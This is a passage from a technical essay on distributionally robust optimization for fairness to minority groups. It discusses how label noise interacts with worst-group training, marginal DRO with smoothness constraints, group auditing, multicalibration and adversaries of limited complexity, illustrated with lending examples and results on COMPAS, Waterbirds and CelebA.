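This may have happened on CelebA, where the smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 photographs, or 0.85 per cent of the total. Setting ε to 0.01 trims about 1,630 photographs, more than the whole group. Zhai and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy peaked at ε = 0.005 and then fell, and they conjecture that about 0.5 per cent of the data is bad. But accuracy would also peak and then fall if larger values of ε had begun to remove blond men.

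Recent methods for noisy labels make the same assumption more openly, that high loss is a sign of a wrong label. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Hard Samples, Bad Labels*, test a loss function that ignores any case if the model assigns a low enough probability to its recorded label. They measure how well it helps to find errors planted in standard image datasets, so their tests cannot show what happens to minorities. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) uses the same set of possible reweightings as DRO but looks for the one with the lowest loss, whereas DRO looks for the highest because it treats high loss as a sign of neglect.

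Removing records can sometimes help the group they describe, because training on badly labelled records can make a model treat that group worse than training without them. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports that, with weak label noise, a model could correctly identify more of a disadvantaged group's deserving members when the group was left out of the training data entirely than when it was included.

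### An experiment in which high-loss cases still helped

A result in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) seems to suggest that trimming is unnecessary. The paper's method, CreDRO, trains several networks and uses their disagreement about a case to measure uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge. The first network trains on the half of each batch with the highest losses, the last on the whole batch, and the others on shares in between.

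They corrupted 10 or 20 per cent of the training labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, then tested whether disagreement could distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from images in other datasets. They measured this by the area under the curve, where guessing scores 50 per cent. With 20 per cent noise, CreDRO scored 88.9 per cent when the other images were house numbers, against 83.8 for a version that picked its training cases at random. With images from CIFAR-100, a dataset with other classes, the scores were 83.6 and 78.9. CreDRO also beat every method that did not use DRO, though an older DRO-based method did better in some comparisons.

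Training on high-loss cases did not harm ordinary accuracy either. With 20 per cent noise, the network trained on the highest-loss half classified 85.4 per cent of the test photographs correctly, compared with 83.8 per cent for the network trained on everything.

Wang and colleagues explain this by arguing that wrong labels produce "erratic and inconsistent" losses during training, while members of a minority have steadily high losses. A rule that selects the worst cases would therefore pick members of the minority more reliably than mislabeled cases. But they did not measure this, and could not have, because their experiment tracked no minority group.

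Arithmetic alone may explain the result. A batch of 128 photographs with 20 per cent noise contains about 26 wrong labels. Even if all 26 fall in the worst-fitted half, the other 38 photographs there are correctly labelled. The wrong labels are spread over nine classes, so each wrong class gets far fewer labels than the right one. But if the network trained on only the worst-fitted fifth, wrong labels could fill the whole selection. COMPAS has only two outcomes, so the flipped labels for similar defendants all change to the same wrong outcome, which may be why 20 per cent noise did so much more harm there.

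### Are wrong labels really erratic?

In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) found little evidence that networks forget mislabelled images more often than correctly labelled ones, which would be expected if wrong labels made losses erratic. They changed 10 per cent of the labels at random and counted how often networks went from classifying an image correctly to misclassifying it during training. On CIFAR-10, this count separated mislabelled from correctly labelled images little better than guessing, with an area under the curve of 0.58. On CIFAR-100, the area was 0.30, which means that mislabelled images tended to be forgotten less often. Maini and colleagues suggest that networks learn wrong labels so late that they have little time left to forget them.

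*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from networks trained to diagnose skin lesions and other conditions from medical images. When an image was mislabelled, the network's prediction usually disagreed with the label throughout training. When an image was correctly labelled but hard to learn, the network often disagreed with the label at first and agreed later. This is nearly the reverse of the explanation for CreDRO, although a hard image does not necessarily belong to a minority.

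Other evidence is mixed. *Loss Knows Best* (2026) reports persistent losses for annotation errors in videos, but it measured them on videos the model had not trained on. *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images* (2026) says that the losses of mislabelled images may either stay high or fluctuate. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) partly supports the explanation by showing that a loss can jump when a model forgets a wrong label it had memorised. So erratic losses occur, but not regularly enough to protect a method that trains on the worst cases.

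Maini and colleagues found a more useful difference between wrongly labelled and rare images by continuing to train the network on a fresh half of the data. The network soon forgot the wrong labels, because the new half contained many similar images with the right ones. It forgot rare images slowly, because little in the new half resembled them. On CIFAR-10, the speed of forgetting identified wrong labels with an area under the curve of 0.94. Deleting the images forgotten fastest improved the network's accuracy on noisy data. Deleting the images learned last, which include many of the rare cases that a model needs, did more damage than deleting images at random.

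### Telling errors from minorities with outside information

High-loss methods do badly on the tests most relevant to fairness, which have both wrong labels and known minorities. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. The minorities are the birds on the opposite background, including only 56 waterbirds on land.

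Flipping 30 per cent of the training labels lowered the worst-group accuracy of AFR, which gives extra weight to individual high-loss cases, from 88.3 to 52.9 per cent. The worst-group accuracy of Group DRO, which is given a group label for every training picture, fell from 90.6 to 52.2 per cent. A likely reason is that the groups are defined partly by bird type. If the flipped labels also determine the groups, hundreds of landbirds on land will be grouped with the 56 real waterbirds there.

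Their own method, POTER, starts from a small set of minority pictures with correct labels and gives more weight to training pictures that resemble pictures in that set with the same label. The weights don't depend on the loss, so a landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird" gets little weight however high its loss, because it looks unlike a real waterbird on land. At 30 per cent noise, POTER's worst-group accuracy was 85.3 per cent. When Jo and colleagues corrupted 60 per cent of the minorities' labels and left the other labels clean, it was still 78.3 per cent, while that of a method that corrects labels using neighbouring pictures fell to 7.5 per cent.

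*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also relies on a small, trusted set of examples with group labels. Its method gave almost no weight to mislabelled minority cases and high weight to most of the correctly labelled ones. The impossibility argument doesn't apply to either method, because both use information that the losses do not contain. But someone has to know the minorities in advance and check their labels.

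Methods without this help are much less precise. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes a way to find minority pictures by how easily a small disturbance changes the network's classification. On Waterbirds, the method flagged 462 pictures, including 169 of the 240 minority pictures, but nearly two thirds of those it flagged belonged to the majority.

### Why lending is not like labelling photographs

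In all these image experiments, each picture has a correct label, and noise means that the recorded label is wrong. Finding and removing wrong labels therefore makes the data more accurate. Loan defaults and reoffending are different because the recorded outcome can be correct and still be a matter of chance.

The hundred borrowers with identical files, of whom twenty default, show what trimming does in that case. At α = 0.5, joint DRO with squared loss forecasts a 40 per cent chance of default, because all twenty defaulters fit into a group of fifty. Trimming removes defaulters first, since they have the highest losses, and the forecast falls as it removes more of them:

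| Share trimmed | Forecast chance of default |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 11% | 20% |
| 20% | 0% |

Trimming 11 per cent happens to give the right answer because it lowers the predicted default rate by as much as joint DRO raises it. Trimming 20 per cent, the share that worked best on COMPAS, produces a model that predicts nobody will default. A better detector of wrong labels would not help, because all twenty defaulters are labelled correctly. An accurate forecast requires keeping them in the data and averaging their losses with those of the eighty similar borrowers who repaid.

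## Can protection be limited to groups defined by their features?

Marginal DRO protects only groups defined by their features, but it requires each person's conditional risk, which is the model's expected loss for people with the same features. A bank cannot observe this risk because it sees only one outcome per borrower and may have no two borrowers with identical features.

Duchi and colleagues avoid this problem in two ways. If each case has several recorded outcomes, they average the case's losses over those outcomes. If it has only one, they use the outcomes of similar cases.

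### Averaging repeated outcomes

Several people can label the same photograph or rate the same sentence. Suppose there are n items with m outcomes each. The estimator averages the loss over each item's m outcomes, then averages the worst α share of the results:

estimated marginal value = the minimum over η of { η + (1/(αn))·Σᵢ (average loss of item i − η)₊ }

With m = 1 this is joint DRO. More outcomes per item leave less room for luck. Take a large set of items that each have a 20 per cent chance of a positive outcome, and a model that correctly forecasts 0.2 for all of them. Under squared loss the true marginal value is again 0.16. At α = 0.2 the estimator gives, on average:

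| Outcomes per item | Estimated loss of the worst fifth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 |

The estimate is too high because some items are in the fifth with the worst averages by chance. Duchi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error is at most a constant times (M/α)·1/√min(m, n), where M is the largest possible loss. The bound depends on whichever is smaller, the number of items or the number of ratings per item. A team with 13 ratings per item therefore cannot improve this guarantee by adding items beyond 13, and halving the bound takes four times as many ratings per item.

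They call this estimator a "gold standard" that is seldom available. A bank cannot lend to the same person a hundred times under the same conditions and count the defaults.

### Learning from similar cases

With one outcome per person, the method starts from another way of writing the quantity inside the marginal dual:

E[(E[loss | X] − η)₊] = the largest E[h(X)·(loss − η)] over weights h(X) between 0 and 1

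The adversary now chooses a weight for each file. People with the same file get the same weight whether they were lucky or not, so their luck averages out. The adversary's best choice is a weight of 1 for files whose conditional risk exceeds η and 0 for the rest.

The right-hand side contains only observed losses, so a bank can compute it from its records. But if every file is unique, the adversary can give each unlucky person a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, which is joint DRO again. Duchi and colleagues therefore require the weights to change gradually. In the simplest version, the weights of two people can differ by at most L times the distance between their files. The reasoning is that people with similar files should have similar conditional risks, so a large difference in loss between near neighbours is probably luck.

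This restricted problem has a dual of its own, which Duchi and colleagues interpret as a plan for transporting loss from one case to another:

smoothed value = the minimum over η and all transfers of { η + (1/(αn))·[ Σᵢ (adjusted lossᵢ − η)₊ + L·Σᵢⱼ distanceᵢⱼ·transferᵢⱼ ] }

A case's adjusted loss is its observed loss, minus the loss the plan moves from it to other cases, plus the loss the plan moves to it from them. Moving one unit of loss adds a penalty of L times the distance and removes at most one unit of excess above η, so moving loss farther than 1/L always adds more penalty than it removes excess.

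For example, suppose a bank has 25 borrowers in five clusters of five. Files within a cluster are 0.1 apart, and files in different clusters are 2 apart. The model forecasts a 20 per cent chance of default for everyone, so each defaulter has a loss of 0.64 and everyone else 0.04. Four clusters have one defaulter each and an average loss of 0.16. The fifth has four defaulters and an average loss of 0.52. At α = 0.2, the smoothed value depends on L as follows:

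| Smoothness constant L | Smoothed loss of the worst fifth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.64 |

At L = 0 transfers carry no penalty, so all losses blend into the overall average of 0.23, and training on this value is average-loss training. At L = 10 the penalty for a transfer within a cluster cancels its benefit, so every loss stays where it is and the result is joint DRO. The useful values of L lie between these two. At L = 1, a lone defaulter's loss can spread with little penalty over four neighbours who repaid. The bad cluster has only one borrower who repaid, and the next nearest are too far away, so most of its loss remains. The smoothed value of 0.54 is close to that cluster's average.

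A cluster can also have a high default rate by chance. If each of its five members had a true default risk of 20 per cent, four or more would default in about one such cluster in 150. A bank with thousands of these clusters would have some with that many defaults, and smoothing would treat them as badly served groups. The remedy is to put more borrowers in each cluster.

### Choosing the form of the weights

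The simplest version can also miss real disadvantage. The true worst group usually has a sharp edge, with weight 1 inside and 0 outside, and weights that change gradually cannot match it. With unlimited data, the smoothed value is therefore never above the true marginal value and may be below it. A guarantee needs a value at least as high as the true one.

Duchi and colleagues prefer a version that replaces the average excess over η with a p-th-power average, for p between 1 and 2. At p = 2 this is the root mean square, which is never smaller than the plain average, so the result is an upper bound on the marginal value. The adversary's best weights are then proportional to the excess. If conditional risk changes gradually, so do these weights, and the smoothness requirement does not exclude them. This version is somewhat more cautious, because the bound also covers population shifts that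 no subgroup of size α could produce.

They compared three kinds of weights in simulations before settling on this one. Weights from a kernel method, which builds smooth functions out of bumps centred on the data, performed worst overall, although their performance fell least as the number of features rose from 2 to 50. Both versions described above did well with one feature and a correctly chosen α. When models were trained with α = 0.15 and tested on the worst 5 per cent, only the version with p above 1 gave reasonable results.

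### Simulations in up to 50 dimensions

The main simulations extend the regression example in which a noisy majority of 85 per cent crowds out a predictable minority. Duchi and colleagues added features unrelated to the outcome, so that the data had 1, 10 or 50 features in total, and trained with α = 0.3. They then measured the true expected loss of the worst-off 5 per cent, which was possible because they had generated the data themselves.

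With 1 or 10 features, marginal DRO substantially outperformed average-loss training and joint DRO from about 500 cases. With 50 features, it learned more slowly, and joint DRO did better at 100 cases. Above 1,000 cases, marginal DRO beat both. Setting p = 2 gave the best results for every number of features tested, although theory suggests that values near 1 follow the marginal value more closely. Using p = 2 is also convenient because standard solvers can handle the resulting problem.

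The method tolerated a wrong α fairly well. The minority's true share was 15 per cent, half the α used in training, but at every test group size the loss stayed within 1.2 times that of an oracle model, which minimises the larger of the two groups' losses. Marginal DRO also beat joint DRO for values of L spanning several orders of magnitude.

These were favourable conditions. The extra features were irrelevant, whereas in a real credit file a minority may be recognisable only from a combination of many features. Duchi and colleagues also chose L using a separate set of 1,000 cases with 100 outcomes each, and a bank with that kind of data could estimate conditional risks directly.

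### Word pairs and wines

The first test on real data used WS353, a set of word pairs that 13 people had rated for similarity from 0 to 10. The model predicted a rating from the difference between the two words' numerical representations. Training treated 1,989 individual ratings as unrelated, with α = 0.3. Repeated ratings were used only to choose L and to judge the results.

All methods had a low average error, but on the worst 5 per cent or so of the test set, average-loss training did little better than guessing. Joint DRO nearly halved the error there, and marginal DRO reduced it further. An earlier version of the paper, *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong), reports a test set of 246 averaged ratings, so the worst 5 per cent is about a dozen word pairs.

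Joint DRO may have done well here because disagreement between raters on a ten-point scale is fairly even, and no rating can be very far from the others.

The wine experiment tested marginal DRO beyond what it guarantees. Duchi and colleagues trained linear models on 1,500 red wines to predict a quality score from chemical measurements, then tested them on white wines, which are not a subgroup of red ones. Marginal DRO had lower losses than both alternatives, both on average and for the worst-off shares of white wines, with L anywhere from 0.1 to 300.

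But each wine had only one score, so the worst-off shares could only be measured by observed loss, which counts wines with unlucky scores along with badly predicted ones. The result for the average white wine does not have this problem. It suggests marginal DRO found a relationship that carried over better from red wine to white, but it is weak evidence about whether the method protects minorities.

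### Predicting reoffending

The test on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, is the closest of these to the fairness problem. Duchi and colleagues trained linear classifiers with α = 0.4 on a random 70 per cent of the records, tested them on the rest, and repeated this 100 times. For each of seven yes-or-no attributes, they split the test set into two groups and recorded the higher of the two error rates. The table gives that error rate for average-loss training, in per cent, then the change in percentage points under each alternative.

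| Attribute | Average-loss training | Joint DRO, p = 2 | Joint DRO, p = 1 | Marginal DRO, L = 0.01 | Marginal DRO, L = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 37.7 | +10.0 | +5.8 | −0.7 | −1.1 |
| Young | 44.6 | +4.0 | +1.2 | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| Black | 37.7 | +9.7 | +5.2 | −1.0 | −1.4 |
| Hispanic | 37.5 | +9.6 | +7.4 | −1.7 | −2.1 |
| Other race | 37.9 | +10.9 | +6.6 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| Female | 37.5 | +9.2 | +5.9 | −1.5 | −1.9 |
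| Misdemeanour | 37.6 | +9.0 | +5.1 | −1.5 | −1.8 |

Joint DRO increased error on the worse-off side of every split, by 4 to 11 points with p = 2. Zhai and colleagues, who tuned their settings for worst-group accuracy, had found a much smaller decline in performance on the same dataset. Marginal DRO reduced error on the worse-off side by about 1 to 3 points on six of the seven splits.

The exception is the split on youth, which started with the highest error and so had the strongest case for protection. The paper's text reports its largest improvement, 3 per cent, for this split, but the table shows error increasing by 1.4 and 0.4 points, the second well within the margin of error. The largest improvement in the table is 2.6 points, for "other race".

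The earlier version of the paper reports results for more values of L. Its figures are again changes in percentage points from average-loss training.

| Method | Young | Range over the other six splits |
|---|---|---|
| Joint DRO, p = 2 | +3.3 | +8.4 to +10.4 |
| Marginal DRO, L = 100 | +2.7 | +7.1 to +10.1 |
| Marginal DRO, L = 50 | +0.1 | +3.1 to +4.3 |
| Marginal DRO, L = 10 | −2.2 | −0.2 to +1.0 |
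| Marginal DRO, L = 0.01 | +1.4 | −2.3 to −0.8 |
| Marginal DRO, L = 0.001 | +0.3 | −2.6 to −1.1 |

At L = 100, the method is nearly as harmful as joint DRO, as the theory predicts. At L = 10, it lowers the highest error in the table by 2.2 points with little harm to other groups, as a worst-group method should. The two smallest values of L help on the other splits but not on this one.

The gains at those smallest values are hard to attribute to subgroup protection. At L = 0.001, two people who differ on ten yes-or-no attributes can differ in weight by only about 0.003, roughly 1 per cent of the average weight. The adversary has almost no freedom, so the model should be nearly the same as under average-loss training, yet it differs by up to 2.6 points. Part of the improvement may come from something else, such as the penalty on large coefficients, which Duchi and colleagues tuned for average-loss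 training and used for every method. The result at L = 10 is better evidence for marginal DRO, though it comes from one group and has a margin of error of 1.3 points.

### What similarity costs

The smoothness assumption is useful only if people have near neighbours, and these become rare as the number of features grows. Duchi and colleagues prove that their model's worst-group loss approaches the best achievable value of their upper bound at a rate of n^(−(p−1)/(d+1)), where d is the number of features. At p = 2, halving the error in this guarantee takes 2^(d+1) times as much data:

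| Number of features | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8 times as much |
| 10 | 2,048 times as much |
| 50 | about 2 quadrillion times as much |

With p = 1.5 and ten features, halving the error takes about 4 million times as much data. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the simulations did far better. Duchi and colleagues suggest this is because the estimate errs mainly in one direction. The error from understating the worst-group loss shrinks at the faster rate of n^(−1/4) whatever the number of features, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Only the error from overstating the loss shrinks at the slow rate.

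Because the method can overstate losses, a bank can trust a low estimate more than a high one, but overstated losses are the original problem. When nobody has a near neighbour, the penalty for transferring losses between people is too high, so each unlucky person's loss stays with that person and the method behaves more like joint DRO. Lowering L reduces the penalty, but it also blends the losses of real minorities with those of other people.

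Someone must also decide what counts as similar. In the example with five clusters, suppose the defaulters in the bad cluster are self-employed, and the bank's distance measure gives employment status so little weight that this cluster lies only 0.1 from an ordinary one. The borrowers are the same, but at L = 1 the smoothed loss of the worst fifth falls from 0.54 to 0.39 because much of the bad cluster's loss now spreads over people in steady jobs. Even a change of units matters, since incomes in dollars produce distances a thousand times larger than incomes in thousands of dollars.

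Earlier proposals for individual fairness, which require a model to treat similar people similarly, need such a measure too. Duchi and colleagues regard these proposals as the closest to their own method, which applies the idea to losses and leaves predictions unconstrained. The method also lets a bank define groups by a few chosen features, such as region, and treat the rest as part of the outcome. This makes neighbours easier to find, but the guarantee then covers only groups defined by those features. A separate extension deals with relevant features that are missing from the files.

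In *Geometry-Calibrated DRO*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) also use the geometry of the data to make DRO less pessimistic. They attribute the pessimism to too much focus on noisy cases. They report that their method, which is for regression, outperforms conventional DRO, but it still depends on a choice of geometry.

The method is also hard to tune. The COMPAS results range from harmful to helpful depending on L, so a bank would want the value with the lowest worst-group loss on fresh data. But measuring that loss without counting luck requires conditional risks, which the method was supposed to estimate. Repeated outcomes solved this problem in the simulations and the word-pair test. A bank sees only one outcome per person, so it must either know some of the groups or guess how quickly risk changes. It must also choose α, which Duchi and colleagues set to 0.15, 0.3 and 0.4 in different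 experiments.

Computing time was once a serious obstacle and is now a smaller one. The transport plan has a variable for every ordered pair of cases, so 10,000 cases require 100 million variables. *DRO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library that processes the constraints in batches and approximates part of the problem. For marginal DRO, this cut the running time from 41 seconds to 0.14 seconds with 1,000 cases, and from over two hours to 2.7 seconds with 10,000.

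Large neural networks also remain a poor match because, as Li and colleagues point out, they can overfit the training data. When a network fits every training case almost perfectly, its training losses are near zero, so the adversary has no badly served group to find.

### Checking a finished model

Li and colleagues, who include one of the inventors of marginal DRO, take on the easier task of measuring the worst-group loss of a model that someone has already trained. This avoids the transport plan and reduces the dependence on the number of features. Their estimator works in stages:

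1. Divide the records into parts and set one aside.
2. On the other parts, train a second model to predict the first model's loss from the attributes that may define a group.
3. On the part set aside, find the α share of people with the highest predicted losses and average those predictions.
4. Correct the average by the mean difference between these people's observed and predicted losses.
5. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the results.

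Suppose the predicted losses for the worst fifth average 0.50, but the same people's observed losses average 0.44. The correction is then −0.06, which brings the estimate to 0.44. In effect, the method picks a group using one set of records and measures its loss on another. Chance variation in the first set can lead it to pick the wrong group, but does not distort the measurement of that group's loss.

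Under their assumptions, the estimate's error shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. This holds even if the loss predictions improve more slowly, as long as their error shrinks faster than n^(−1/3). Li and colleagues also give a bound that has no explicit term for the number of attributes and depends instead on how well the second model predicts losses on new records. High dimensions therefore cause difficulty by making those losses harder to predict. If the second model cannot recognise a badly served group, the method will measure some other group and report a loss that is too low.

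They suggest two practical ways to choose α. For a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, they set α at 5 per cent, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over. A developer can also fix the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest group size at which the model stays within it.

On data from 4,788 patients, a simple linear model did about as well as more complex ones for the worst-off 5 per cent, which supports using it. But all the models had a loss in that group of up to six times the average. The estimate cannot show how much of that extra loss a better model could remove, since some patients' doses may be harder to predict.

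A test on satellite photographs shows how the estimate can guide a choice between models. Li and colleagues compared four neural networks that identify land use, all about 60 per cent accurate on images from 2002 to 2013. A network called DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss, at 2.44, compared with 2.78 for a network based on CLIP, a model pre-trained on 400 million captioned images. But the CLIP network had clearly the lowest estimated worst-group loss when groups were defined by information such as region and year.

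The CLIP network then did best on images from 2016 to 2018. It was 56 per cent accurate overall, compared with 51 to 53 per cent for the others, and 38 per cent accurate on images from Africa, compared with 31 to 33 per cent. Its average loss on the African images was 3.08, compared with 4.46 for DenseNet IRM. The comparison involves only four networks, and CLIP's much larger training set may explain its advantage, but the worst-group estimate was enough to pick out CLIP using only the older images.

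## Can the adversary be limited to simple groups?

Smoothness restrictions stop helping when nobody has a near neighbour. Another way to restrict the adversary is to limit how complicated a group's definition can be. A bank can describe "self-employed women under thirty" in a few words, and the same words will identify such women among next year's applicants. But to describe a set of borrowers who merely had bad luck, the bank would have to list them one by one.

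This difference can be measured in bits, with the length of a group's description being the number of yes-or-no answers needed to specify it. Suppose a bank has 1,000 borrowers and records 20 independent yes-or-no attributes, each true of half the borrowers. Fixing the values of any three attributes defines a group of about 125 borrowers. There are 9,120 such groups, so specifying one takes about 13 bits, while specifying an arbitrary set of 125 borrowers takes about 540.

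When the list of groups is short, the adversary is also less likely to find one whose default rate is high by chance. If every borrower has a 20 per cent chance of default, a group's rate can exceed 20 per cent only by chance. The table shows roughly the highest default rate an adversary would find among groups containing an eighth of the borrowers.

| Borrowers | Groups defined by three attributes | Arbitrary groups |
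|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 34% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 24% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 21% | 100% |

With simple groups, the excess shrinks as records accumulate. With arbitrary groups it never does.

### Groups from a bounded class

Kearns and colleagues make this precise with the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of rules is. It is the largest number of people for whom the class can pick out every possible subset. Rules of the form "income below x" have dimension 1, because they can include or exclude any one person but can't pick out the richer of two people without the poorer. Linear rules, which add up weighted attributes and compare the total with a cut-off, have dimension d + 1 for d attributes. The class of all groups has infinite dimension.

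With m records, the difference between the measured and the true fairness violation (a group's gap times its population share) is, for all groups and classifiers at once, at most of the order of

√( (dimension of classifiers + dimension of groups) · log m / m )

The number of groups has little effect on how much data is needed. Going from 10 yes-or-no attributes to 20 raises the number of intersections from about a thousand to about a million, but only doubles the data needed. The guarantee is still weak for small groups. Knowing the violation to within 0.001 means knowing the gap to within 0.01 for a group that makes up a tenth of the population, but only to within 0.1 for one that makes up a hundredth.

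To train a classifier under so many constraints, they set up a game between a learner and an auditor. Each round has two moves:

1. The learner picks the classifier with the best balance between low error and fairness to the subgroups found so far.
2. The auditor searches the class for the subgroup that the learner's classifiers, taken together, treat most unfairly, and adds it to the list.

The result is a random mixture of the learner's classifiers, so two applicants with identical files can get different decisions. Kearns and colleagues prove that one version of the game, in which the learner adds random noise to its choices, gets close to the best fair mixture in a reasonable number of rounds. In their experiments, they used a simpler version that is faster per round, but they can only prove that it converges eventually.

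### Why a clean audit proves little

The auditor's move is to solve a learning problem. The auditor labels each person with the classifier's decision, then looks for a rule in the class that predicts those decisions from protected attributes alone. If some rule predicts them better than guessing, the people it picks out, or everyone else, have an unusual acceptance rate.

If a classifier accepts only black men and white women, race alone predicts its decisions correctly half the time, and so does gender. The rule "accepted if a black man" is right 75 per cent of the time, since it is wrong only about white women, and so it exposes the unfairness. For classifiers that accept half of all people, Kearns and colleagues prove that a group with violation γ gives a rule with accuracy of at least ½ + γ, and that a rule with accuracy ½ + γ gives a group with a violation of at least γ/2.

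Auditing is therefore equivalent to a form of agnostic learning, which means searching a class for a good rule without assuming that any rule in it is correct. This is known to be hard. Under standard assumptions about computation, there are populations on which no efficient algorithm can audit even the groups defined by linear rules or simple combinations of attributes. Practical audits use shortcuts such as linear regression, which often work. A bank can check any group that a shortcut finds, but the classifier may still be unfair if the shortcut finds none.

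The main test was to predict which of the 1,994 American communities in the Communities and Crime dataset had a high rate of violent crime. The groups were sets of communities defined by linear rules on 18 protected attributes, all related to race. Always guessing the more common answer gives an error rate of 30 per cent. Kearns and colleagues report that their method approximately equalised false positive rates across these groups while keeping useful accuracy. In their follow-up study of four datasets, they found that large gains in fairness came with a mild loss of accuracy.

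They measured both on the training records, which matters because the dataset has so few communities. It has 128 features, so the two dimensions add up to about 148, and the formula gives a possible error of about 0.75 before constants, while the violation can never exceed 0.25. Kearns and colleagues expect results on new data to be much better than this worst case, but the theory doesn't guarantee this for a dataset this small.

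### Calibration for every group

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues independently proposed a similar guarantee, multicalibration, for models that output probabilities. A forecast is calibrated if, among people given a 20 per cent chance of default, about 20 per cent default. Multicalibration requires this within every group in a chosen class. Suppose a bank gives a forecast of 20 per cent to 200 borrowers, of whom 100 are self-employed and 100 are employees. If 30 of the self-employed and 10 of the employees default, the forecast is calibrated overall but too low for the self-employed and too high for the employees.

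A model can meet this guarantee despite irreducible noise. A forecast equal to each person's true chance of default is calibrated for every group defined by features, however unpredictable its members are. Joint DRO's forecast of 50 per cent for the hundred borrowers with identical files would fail, because only 20 of them default. The class of groups still has to be limited, because if it included "people who defaulted", only a perfect forecast could pass.

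According to Kearns and colleagues, the algorithm for multicalibration also needs an agnostic learner to search the class, so the same hardness applies.

### An adversary that has to learn

In worst-group training, a second neural network can take the place of a fixed class of groups. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, let such a network choose how much weight each case gets. The likelihood ratio in the title is how much more common a case is in the adversary's population than in the training data. Each training step works as follows:

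1. Draw a batch of cases and compute the model's loss on each.
2. Let the adversary's network give each case a score f, based on its features and its label. The case's weight is e^f divided by the total of e^f over the batch.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted loss.
4. At the same time, adjust the adversary to increase the weighted loss minus a penalty, τ·Σ weight·log(weight), for moving away from equal weights.

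An unrestricted adversary sets each case's weight from the loss alone. An adversary that is a network has to learn one function for all cases, so it should pick up a systematic pattern of failures more easily than scattered mislabelled cases.

The tests used two text datasets and two image datasets. In the film reviews, the opening word "So," predicts the label in about 95 per cent of cases, and models that rely on it fail on the rest. The tweets are labelled by type, such as hateful or abusive, and the groups combine label and dialect. The table gives the percentage accuracy for the worst-off group.

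| Dataset | Average-loss training | Joint DRO | Trained adversary | Group DRO with known groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2.2 | 24.4 | 50.7 | 67.7 |
| Tweets | 19.6 | 11.2 | 53.5 | 55.2 |
| Waterbirds | 68.3 | 44.7 | 73.5 | 85.6 |
| CelebA | 40.3 | 36.0 | 55.8 | 89.2 |

The trained adversary beat joint DRO on every dataset. On the tweets it nearly matched Group DRO, which was given the groups. The trained adversary also lowered average accuracy, from 95.1 to 86.6 per cent on the film reviews and from 81.6 to 76.6 per cent on the tweets. On Waterbirds, another unrestricted form of DRO came within 1.3 points of the trained adversary, a gap smaller than the variation between runs.

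Michel and colleagues then replaced a growing share of the film reviews' training labels with random ones. At 10 per cent, average accuracy fell from around 85 to 65 per cent with the unrestricted methods, but by only about 5 points with the trained adversary. As the noise increased, the unrestricted methods quickly fell to 50 per cent accuracy in every group, no better than guessing. Duchi and colleagues had warned of this needless pessimism. With the trained adversary, accuracy also fell in every group, but much more slowly. When half of the labels had been replaced, none of the methods did better than guessing.

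The weights suggest why the trained adversary did better. Positive reviews beginning with "So," were a badly served minority that made up 2.5 per cent of the data. They made up 26 per cent of the top tenth of reviews by adversary weight, but only 9 per cent of the top tenth by loss. Many of the highest-loss reviews, such as "that's a cheat," were simply hard to classify.

It is less clear that the adversary's simplicity protects the method. On the film reviews, the adversary had the same architecture as the classifier, so it could have learned complicated groups, but Michel and colleagues suspected that it never had time to. In a toy problem, they let the adversary take several steps for each step of the classifier, and worst-group accuracy fell, especially with larger adversaries. Instability was part of the cause, since training failed to converge even with a linear adversary when it took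 100 steps at a time. Still, if the method works because its adversary learns slowly, it is hard to offer it as a guarantee.

### A budget of bits

Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Bitrate-Constrained DRO*, limit the adversary's complexity directly. They start from a prior distribution over weighting rules, fixed without looking at the data, that favours simple rules. The adversary then chooses its own distribution over rules and solves

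maximise E[weight · (loss − η)], with weights between 0 and 1 and KL(adversary's choice ‖ prior) ≤ γ

The KL divergence measures how many extra bits it takes to describe a choice that departs from the prior, so γ limits the number of extra bits. The rest of the formula matches the one Duchi and colleagues use for marginal DRO, except that their weights cannot depend on outcomes and must change smoothly. With a suitable prior, the limit on bits for a linear rule becomes a limit on the sum of its squared coefficients. Setlur and colleagues also use a small network with a noisy bottleneck that lets little information through. They prove that the error in estimating the worst-group loss grows with √(γ/n), so γ plays a role similar to the VC dimension.

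They compared the method with JTT ("just train twice"), which trains a model, then trains again with extra weight on the cases it got wrong. Worst-group accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Dataset | Average-loss training | Joint DRO | JTT | Bitrate-constrained DRO | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 71.0 | 75.5 | 86.6 | 86.3 | 91.1 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 64.7 | 81.3 | 80.9 | 88.4 |
| CivilComments | 57.2 | 60.2 | 69.4 | 68.7 | 70.0 |

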